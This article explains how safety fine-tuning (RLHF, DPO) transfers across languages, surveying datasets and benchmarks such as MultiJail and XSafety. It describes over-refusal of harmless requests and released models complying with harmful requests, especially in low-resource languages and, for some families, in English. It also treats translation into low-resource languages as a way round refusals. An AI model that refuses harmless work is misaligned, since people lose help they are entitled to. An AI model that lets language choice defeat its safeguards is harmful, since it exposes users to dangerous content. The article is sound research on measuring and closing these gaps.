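# Safety fine-tuning across languages: why English feedback may not cover other languages, and how to collect feedback in many

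## How models learn to refuse, and how much of the teaching is in English

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. By the time it begins, the model has already processed a very large amount of text in many languages and can write fluently in a good number of them. Developers use far fewer examples and judgements to teach refusal, and most of the publicly available ones are in English. But people also ask the same model questions in languages such as Hindi, Yoruba and Tajik. A developer who has trained refusals only in English is relying on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. How safe it is to rely on this depends partly on what the training optimises and which prompts it uses.

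### From text prediction to preference pairs

A large language model first learns to predict text. In pretraining, its developer trains it on documents, largely from the internet, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. This objective does not distinguish helpful answers from dangerous ones, so a model with no further training responds to a harmful request by continuing the text in some likely way.

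*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually full account of the later stages. It describes how OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers to one prompt yield 36 comparisons.

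A preference pair, the basic unit of this training, consists of two answers to one prompt, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. For the prompt "How do I shoot a good portrait at dusk?", answer A suggests a wide aperture and turning the sitter towards the remaining light, while answer B declines to discuss shooting people. An annotator marks A as better, which teaches the model not to mistake a question about photography for a threat. When the prompt is harmful, the annotator marks the refusal as better. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduced RefusEU, a dataset of such pairs in which the preferred answer to every unsafe prompt is a refusal and the rejected answer complies.

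### The reward model and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs in two steps. First the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a numerical score *r(x, y)*. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to preferences. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, the probability that a person prefers answer *y₁* to answer *y₂* is

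$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the reward model gives the photography advice 2.0 and the mistaken refusal 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a person prefers the advice is about 0.82. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the pairs in a dataset *D*, where *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the other one:

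$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For the scores above, the loss is about 0.20. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the loss would be about 1.70, and training would adjust its parameters more. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has read, though its scores are an imperfect substitute for an annotator's judgment. In an experiment with InstructGPT's labelers, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group about 70% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

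In the second step the language model, now called the policy and written π, produces answers to prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards answers that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the other term measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned to judge, where its scores are unreliable, or could collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The procedure takes much less computation than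 pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning run took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

These formulas average over the prompts in *D*. If nearly all of those prompts are in English, hardly any term in the objective contains a Tajik prompt, and any change in the model's behaviour in Tajik is a by-product of training on English.

### Direct preference optimization

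RLHF is awkward to run, since it needs a separate reward model and fresh samples from the policy throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO). Their derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

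Here *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But the equation can also run backwards, to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with *Z(x)* cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the language model alone:

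$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the photography pair is about 0.69. If training makes the policy a hundred times likelier than the reference to write the advice and a hundred times less likely to write the refusal, the loss falls to about 0.34 with β at 0.1. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

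"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" reports experiments only on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the method it introduced, DPO, has since become one of the most widely used for training on preferences. DPO also suits work on other languages, because a team with a few thousand preference pairs in Polish can train on them directly, without a reward model that works in Polish.

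### Measuring refusals

A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asks, sometimes with a reason or a safer suggestion. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, calls the ability to refuse a core safety guardrail. Researchers usually test this ability by measuring the unsafe-answer rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers unsafely. A model that gives unsafe answers to 30 of 1,000 harmful prompts in Polish has a rate of 3% in that language.

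Papers report this quantity under several names. Attack success rate usually means the same thing, as does jailbreak success rate when the prompts are jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Compliance rate can run higher because it often counts every answer that is not a refusal. This can include irrelevant replies that don't help anyone do harm, which a model may give when it understands a language poorly and misreads a harmful request.

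Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, as answer B does above. It needs a separate measure because a model that refuses every request has an unsafe-answer rate of zero.

### Languages with much data and with little

Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource according to how much digital text and how many language tools it has. The most common scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, using the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and, as a measure of unlabelled text, the number of Wikipedia pages. The table gives their counts. Some of the example languages come from *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), which assigns classes to several languages that recur in safety research.

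| Class | Digital resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Tajik, Bashkir, Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Yoruba, Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Thai, Belarusian, Indonesian, Hebrew |
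| 4 | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Polish, Russian, Korean, Vietnamese |
| 5 | Much of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French |

A language with more speakers is not always in a higher class. Tajik has about 8.4 million first-language speakers and is in class 1, while Belarusian has 5.1 million and is in class 3. Yoruba has 47 million first-language speakers and Polish has 40 million, but Yoruba is two classes lower.

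*Shoulders of Giants* (2024) reports that class 5 still had only seven languages when Ranathunga and de Silva updated the classification in 2022. It also found nothing for the typical class 0 language on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets.

For safety work, a more important limit is that the scale counts public resources. A developer may have trained a particular model on much more or much less Tajik than those resources suggest. Authors also use "low-resource" loosely, as Ivanova points out. For instance, Krasnodębska and colleagues group Polish with the low-resource languages in their RefusEU experiments, although Joshi and colleagues put it in class 4. A finding about "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the languages studied.

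### How much of the teaching is in English

InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English, and its labelers were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The model was a starting point for instruction-following in general but a poor example of safety training. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and did not train the model to refuse. They wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it followed harmful instructions. InstructGPT also sometimes followed instructions in other languages, an early sign of transfer, since these were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues thought this important because having people supervise a model on every task would be prohibitively expensive.

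In the same year, Anthropic collected data meant to make a model harmless, as part of an all-English dataset that researchers call HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers saw two responses at a time and chose the more helpful one or, when they were deliberately trying to draw out bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which reused the dataset, gives its size as 42,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 44,000 for helpfulness.

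Most of the open preference datasets that followed were also in English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares eight well-known general-purpose ones released between April 2022 and December 2024, and only Open Assistant (2023) is multilingual. UltraFeedback and Nectar, which used GPT-4 instead of people as the annotator, contain only English samples. The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset itself adds pairs in 13 other languages, but NVIDIA filtered out potentially unsafe prompts, so a model trained on it would learn little about refusing. PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset that does focus on safety, consists of English pairs (*MPO*, 2025).

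*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the broadest count, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are only in English. Ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The remaining 16 combine English with at least one other language. One dataset covers 106 languages through machine translation from English, while the other 143 together cover 31.

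The figure of 78.5% mostly describes tests, which makes it weaker evidence about training. Of the 144 datasets, 112 exist for evaluation, and only six consist of good exchanges between users and models that someone created specifically for training. The reviewers also defined safety broadly, to include social bias. The focus on English in tests is itself a problem, because a developer who relies on public tests is likely to notice a failure in English long before the same failure in Yoruba.

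Safety research outside English also leans towards the languages that already have the most data. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that 89.7% of their datasets include at least one class 5 language (the class with the most data), while 7.7% include one from class 0 (the class with the least). The most frequent languages other than English were Chinese, French and Italian. The shortage is probably worse for training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) drew on 50 studies and listed the lack of preference data in speakers' own languages among the causes of weaker safety in those languages.

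Safety research also concentrates on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted 118 safety papers from 2024 that dealt only with English and 35 that dealt with other languages. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so readers could easily assume the results applied to language models in general.

All of this concerns public data and published research, but the leading laboratories mostly don't publish the mix of languages they use in their own safety training. Yong and colleagues also reviewed the system reports of 24 leading models, 20 of them widely multilingual, and found that only five reported both safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) in several languages. A laboratory may have done safety training in other languages without reporting it, since companies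 buy a good deal of annotation that they never release, and some of it may well be in Hindi or Korean.

An outsider who sees a commercial model refuse a harmful request in Korean usually cannot tell whether the model learned this from Korean examples or carried it over from English. Tests of released models can measure the gaps between languages, but separating the two explanations requires experiments in which researchers choose the training languages.

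## Why feedback in one language need not cover the others

A set of English preference pairs contains no direct information about how a model should answer in Tajik. Training on those pairs may still change its Tajik answers, because the same network produces answers in both languages. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues note in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) that researchers often treat languages other than English as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The RLHF objective directly shapes the model's answers only on the training prompts, so its effect on other prompts depends on how the network generalizes.

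### What the objective leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues derive the exact solution of the RLHF objective, π\* (the reference policy reweighted by exp(*r*/β)), for a policy with no restrictions on its form, one that can hold a separate distribution over answers for every prompt. Such a policy is a giant lookup table with one row of parameters per prompt. No two prompts share a row, so training can maximise each prompt's contribution to the average separately. For a prompt *x*, that contribution (the expected reward minus the KL penalty) equals

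$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term with *Z(x)* does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best row is π\*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(*r*/β) in the role of the likelihood. Practical algorithms only approximate this objective, so a trained model will not match the formula exactly.

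The derivation covers the prompts in *D* and no others. A prompt outside *D* contributes nothing to the objective, and any row for it would give the same total. But training starts from the reference model, and the gradient for an absent prompt's row is zero, so that row never moves:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{trained}}(y\mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi^*(y\mid x) & \text{if } x \in D \\[1ex] \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } x \notin D \end{cases}$$

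Suppose the reference model refuses some harmful request 5% of the time in both English and Tajik. The reward model scores every refusal 3 points above every compliant answer, and β is 0.5. Training on the English prompt multiplies the odds of refusal by *e*⁶, about 403, raising its probability from 5% to about 96%. The probability of refusal in Tajik stays at 5%. DPO would not change the Tajik probability either, since its loss also covers only pairs in *D*.

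This derivation applies to any two different prompts, even in the same language. A lookup table trained on an English request would also learn nothing about an English paraphrase of it. Real models do learn something about paraphrases, because prompts share parameters. Any safety that English-only training adds in Tajik must therefore come through the parameters that the two languages share.

### How training on one prompt changes another

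Ren and Sutherland gave a formula for this effect in 2024, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to over-refusal. After one small training step on prompt *x* with answer *y*, the log-probabilities of the answers to a different prompt *x′* change by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\; K(x',x)\; G(x,y)$$

Here η is the learning rate and *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw outputs on the training prompt. *A* converts a change in raw outputs on *x′* into a change in log-probabilities. Transfer depends on *K*, which compares how the parameters affect the outputs for the two prompts. If the outputs for the two prompts depend on entirely separate parameters, *K* is zero and the model behaves like the lookup table.

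*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes *K* as the similarity of two inputs in the model's gradient space and shows, on images of handwritten digits, that it stays fairly stable during training. If the same holds for language models, pretraining largely determines how much safety training on an English prompt will help with a Tajik one.

The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer. This matters less for refusals, because they often open with a stock phrase. In a March 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers used the "I" of "I apologize" as a proxy for Claude 3.5 Haiku's initial decision to refuse.

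### A toy example

A toy model with invented numbers shows how uneven the result can be. Let *h* be how strongly a model registers harm in a prompt, and suppose that English-only training has produced this rule:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(-5 + 2h)$$

The model applies the rule in every language. Only *h* differs.

| The same harmful request in | *h* | Refusal logit | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
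| English | 4.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Spanish | 3.6 | 2.2 | 90% |
| A low-resource language | 0.8 | −3.4 | 3% |

Spanish keeps 90% of the English signal and loses only five percentage points of refusals. The low-resource language keeps 20% of the signal and loses nearly all of its refusals, because its logit falls far below zero, the point at which the model refuses half the time. If the model ignored *h* before training, it refused 0.7% of the time in every language. English feedback has therefore more than quadrupled refusals in the low-resource language, but the rate is still so low that it protects almost nobody.

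More English training is a poor remedy. Raising the weight on *h* from 2 to 3 increases refusals to 99.9% in English but only to 7% in the low-resource language. Reaching 50% in the low-resource language takes a weight of 6.25. At that weight, the model also refuses 78% of harmless English requests with an *h* of 1, such as a question about shooting a portrait at dusk, up from 5% at a weight of 2.

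Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured something close to *h* in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, across 23 languages. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower and less often reached the range in which the models refuse. The models still refused 43.9% of harmful prompts in these languages on average, so the toy numbers exaggerate the typical gap. They don't exaggerate the worst gap, since Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% in Amharic.

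### Three explanations of a gap

A low refusal rate in some language can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

One cause is missing feedback. The model separates harmful from harmless requests in the language, but it hasn't been trained to refuse when the harm signal is as weak as it is there. In the toy model, suppose *h* is 0.1 for harmless requests in the low-resource language and 0.8 for harmful ones. Some feedback in that language could teach the model to multiply the signal by five for requests in that language. It would then refuse 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

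Another reason is that the model may have seen so little of the language in pretraining that it connects the words only weakly to concepts such as poison or fraud. If harmless requests now have an *h* of 0.7, the same fivefold correction still makes the model refuse 95% of harmful requests, but it also makes it refuse 88% of harmless ones. The model barely distinguishes the two kinds of request, and the amount of feedback anyone is likely to collect won't be enough to separate them.

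A model may also understand a language poorly, which causes the irrelevant replies that inflate compliance rates. Refusal examples might then teach it to react to particular words, so it would miss harmful requests that lack them.

| Explanation | Behaviour before any feedback in the language | Predicted effect of adding that feedback | What else should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | Competent answers to harmless and harmful requests alike | A few examples close most of the gap, with little over-refusal | Adjusting the refusal threshold for that language |
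| Weak representation | On-topic answers, with weaker performance on other tasks too | Small gains, or gains that come with over-refusal | More text in the language during pretraining |
| Poor understanding | Many irrelevant answers | Compliance rate falls, unsafe-answer rate changes little | Better general ability in the language |

The last two both stem from pretraining and overlap, but counting irrelevant answers separately helps to tell them apart. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, sorted GPT-4's replies to harmful prompts into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. About 20% were irrelevant in low-resource languages and almost none in high-resource ones. Even with the irrelevant replies excluded, the harmful rate was much higher in the low-resource languages. Poor understanding therefore accounts for some of the missing refusals but not for the unsafe answers. Miao,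 Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, make the same point with one example, in which a model answers a general-knowledge question correctly in a language and then complies with a harmful request in that language.

It is harder to tell whether missing feedback or weak representation is the cause, because there is evidence for both. When Shen and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 7B on feedback translated in equal amounts into high- and low-resource languages, the low-resource languages improved far less. They suspected a shortage of pretraining text, and found that additional multilingual pretraining helped slightly. Lemofouet and colleagues report that safety gains tend to be larger in languages that pretraining covered better. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's internal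 representation of harm in English, though this evidence is correlational.

But Aziz and colleagues found that a signal of harm was usually still present in the many languages where the models seldom refused. A measure of harm learned from ten high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts well above chance in all 23 languages. They then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to tune a method that adjusts a model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights. On average, this raised the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. This is roughly what we would expect if the models seldom refused because they lacked feedback in those languages.

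These results are less contradictory than they look, because Shen and colleagues used an older model, machine-translated feedback and languages with very little text, such as Kamba and Igbo. The explanation may also vary between models. In the experiment by Aziz and colleagues, the classifier had mistaken 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered for harmless ones, which suggests a weak representation of harm. Of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered, the classifier had correctly flagged 68%. The best single explanation for these models seems to be that the signal of harm is present but weak in other languages, and the threshold for refusal is set for English. A developer would have to check this in each language.

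### What the argument proves

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training can generalise less widely than the capabilities a model gains in pretraining, and called this mismatched generalization. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) similarly reports that student models learned safe and unsafe behaviour about equally well in training but carried the safe behaviour over to new tasks less well.

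Suppose one policy refuses harmful requests in every language and another refuses them only in English. Both earn the same reward on English prompts, so no amount of English feedback favours one over the other. Good results on English prompts therefore don't guarantee good results in other languages, though this argument doesn't show how often a policy does well in English but poorly elsewhere.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model in which training favors a policy that works only in the training setting. They first taught it to imitate two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly under the label "Distribution: A" and refused the same questions under "Distribution: B", and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions with label A then raised accuracy there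 from 40% to 63% and cut it from 40% to zero under label B. The model could still answer the questions, but training had led it to imitate Alice. In a variant, Alice reasoned in English and Bob in Chinese, and training under one label again damaged performance under the other.

The researchers designed this model to fail and do not expect natural failures to look much like it, so it is weak evidence of how likely an English-only policy is in practice. Their mathematical analysis is more informative. They prove that, under idealised training on a mixture of fixed policies, every policy scoring below the best one dies out. If several tie for best, the one with the largest initial share gains further on the others. English-only training would then strengthen whichever way of generalising the model already favoured, which could well be the broad one that covers other languages too.

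### The reply from shared concepts

There are good reasons to expect feedback in one language to carry over to others, at least in large models. Anthropic researchers recorded which features (internal units that respond to a recognisable concept) became active in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it read paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. Near the input and output, features were mostly specific to one language. In the middle layers, a text and its translation activated many of the same features. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more of this overlap than a smaller model did, most noticeably for pairs of languages with different alphabets. In a plain-language summary of this work, Anthropic reports that shared circuitry increases with scale.

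The same researchers suggest that a model learns many separate categories of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines these into general features for harmful requests, which trigger a refusal. This is a hypothesis, based partly on how few refusal features they found when they looked only at pretraining data. If it is right, and if the categories of harm are already common to many languages, fine-tuning on English feedback has to combine them only once, and *h* in the toy model would be close to 4 everywhere.

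Other experiments support parts of this account. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. Their 12-layer models all formed a space shared between languages in the middle layers, and so did a model trained without English, so the sharing does not depend on English being dominant. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that harmful prompts translated into other languages activate the same safety-related neurons as the English originals. Studies of refusal directions also find much in common between languages, although *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that this holds in some model architectures but not others.

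The reply makes broad transfer likely for well-resourced languages in large models, but it doesn't remove the problem. A prompt must pass through early layers that are specific to its language before it can benefit from the shared middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues saw their models' first layers use their capacity to reassemble Arabic words that the tokenizer had split into fragments. They traced failures outside English partly to this and partly to weaker features in the middle and late layers. Arabic is also far from the hardest case, since it belongs to class 5, as do the other languages in their study and in Anthropic's overlap measurements (English, French, German and Chinese). For a class 1 language such as Tajik, the size of *h* still needs to be measured.

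## How refusal rates differ between languages in released models

The effect of a model's harm signal on its answers is easier to measure than the signal itself. Researchers send a released model the same harmful requests in several languages and compare the rates of unsafe answers. The first large tests, in 2023, found that English was safest and that languages with little text tended to do worst. A much larger test in 2026 found that pattern in some model families and the opposite in others. It also showed how much a reported gap between languages can depend on the prompts, the judge and the counting method.

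### The first benchmarks

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. Most of the prompts came from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset. The researchers picked three languages at each of three resource levels, based on their share of Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. High-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) each made up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource ones (Arabic, Korean and Thai) between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) less than 0.1%. These levels differ from the classes of Joshi and colleagues, who put Arabic in the top class.

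Google Translate turned the answers into English, and GPT-4 labelled each one safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). The table shows the share of all answers that GPT-4 labelled unsafe.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Bengali alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 12.7% |

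In English, ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers out of 315. Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. The trend is less smooth than the averages suggest, because Bengali accounts for much of it. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate for low-resource languages drops to about 8%, below its average for medium-resource languages.

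XSafety, the benchmark from *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), appeared in the same month and concentrates on widely spoken languages. It has 2,800 prompts on 14 safety issues, nearly all from a Chinese dataset, which were machine-translated and then corrected by professional translators. Its ten languages are the seven in the top resource class plus Russian, Hindi and Bengali. Across four models, the average unsafe-answer rate was 8.0% in English and 22.9% in the other languages. The gap was larger for ChatGPT (1.0% in English and 15.9% in the others) than for Google's PaLM-2 (10.3% and 18.7%).

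Bengali was again the worst language, at 47.0%. Japanese was third worst, at 29.9%, although few languages have more public data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mix of languages in pretraining, where even a major language can be rare. Chinese, for instance, made up only 0.13% of the text Meta used for LLaMA-2.

Unsafe-answer rates from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, even for the same model and language. MultiJail and XSafety tested the same version of ChatGPT, but its unsafe-answer rate on Chinese prompts was 2.2% in MultiJail and 8.1% in XSafety, and on Bengali prompts it was 28.3% and 37.4%. XSafety covers a wider range of problems, including insults and social bias. It also counts wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about physical danger as unsafe, though a model may get these wrong just because it reads the language poorly.

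### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

In May 2026, Stanford researchers used MultiJail again, with newer models and far more data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). Most were the smaller, cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their leading models. The researchers ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of the ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 scored.

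A plain unsafe-answer rate cannot show why a model failed. The prompt may be difficult in any language, the language may be difficult for every model, or one model may be weak in that language. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. Here the pupil is a model configuration *j*, the question is a prompt *i* in language *L*, and a correct answer is a safe one:

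$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

The first bracket holds the configuration's ability and the second holds the difficulty of answering safely.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | The general safety of configuration *j* |
| δ_jL | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) that configuration is in language *L* than in English |
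| β_i | The difficulty of prompt *i* in English |
| γ_L | The extra difficulty of language *L*, the same for all prompts and configurations |
| τ_iL | The extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language |
| α_i | How sharply prompt *i* separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. In an example with invented numbers, a configuration has θ = 0.9 and a prompt has β = −0.5 and α = 2, so the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2.8), or about 94%. If Javanese adds 0.3 to the difficulty and the configuration's ability is 0.2 lower there, the probability falls to 86%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1 in Javanese, the probability falls to 45%. The τ term can therefore identify a request that the model handles badly in a language where it is otherwise fairly safe.

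The data alone can't determine γ and τ, because a higher γ and a lower τ for every prompt would fit equally well. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language and held τ close to zero for them. In their simulations, when half of the prompts were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, which is worse than picking at random. The method worked much better when some prompts were harder outside English and others were easier, as appears to be the case in the real data. The estimates of τ are still less reliable than the raw rates.

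### Models that are least safe in English

The study's most surprising result is already visible in the raw rates. Zhang and colleagues call these jailbreak success rates, although most MultiJail prompts are plain harmful requests.

| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-answer rate, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
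| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

GPT models often had their highest unsafe-answer rates in Swahili or Javanese, much as the 2023 benchmarks would predict. Three of the five Claude configurations were also safer in English. But 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest unsafe-answer rate in English. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. For the Grok versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

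The figure of 22 overstates the evidence because four settings of one model behave almost identically. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. Four of the 16 are versions of Grok. English was the least safe language in the dataset as a whole, mostly because Grok has high rates and makes up a large share of the configurations. DeepSeek's overall rate is so low that its reversal probably matters little to users.

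The reversal also appears outside MultiJail. On a sample of XSafety prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English. Eight more GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok ones left it, though some of this movement is probably noise because the XSafety test used only one response per prompt. Some released models therefore seem to be less safe in English than in Bengali, but outside the Grok family it is harder to say which ones. Open models also differ. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) finds that Llama is most vulnerable in English, while Olmo's vulnerability rises from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation.

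The reversal is probably not due to Grok understanding Bengali or Javanese too poorly to do harm. Zhang and colleagues had a second model look for replies that showed a failure to understand the language, and it found them in only about 2% of Grok's replies in the three low-resource languages. Leaving them out changed each language's rate by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 of the responses from configurations that were least safe in English, and typically found detailed compliance in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language.

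The prompts may also lose some of their force in translation. All of MultiJail's prompts come from English sources, and their slang and American references may work better in English. The researchers doubt this explanation because the reversal also appears in XSafety and affects some model families but not others. Their argument is reasonable but doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Their scale counts a vague reply that gives only general information as safe, so a model that complies less competently in Javanese would look safer in that language even if it understood the request. They offer no mechanism for the reversal, and the companies may have trained for different balances of helpfulness and caution.

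### Gaps for particular prompts

Some of the variation comes from individual prompts. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder to answer safely than expected from the language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more common for requests about theft, weapons and other physical matters than for those about discrimination.

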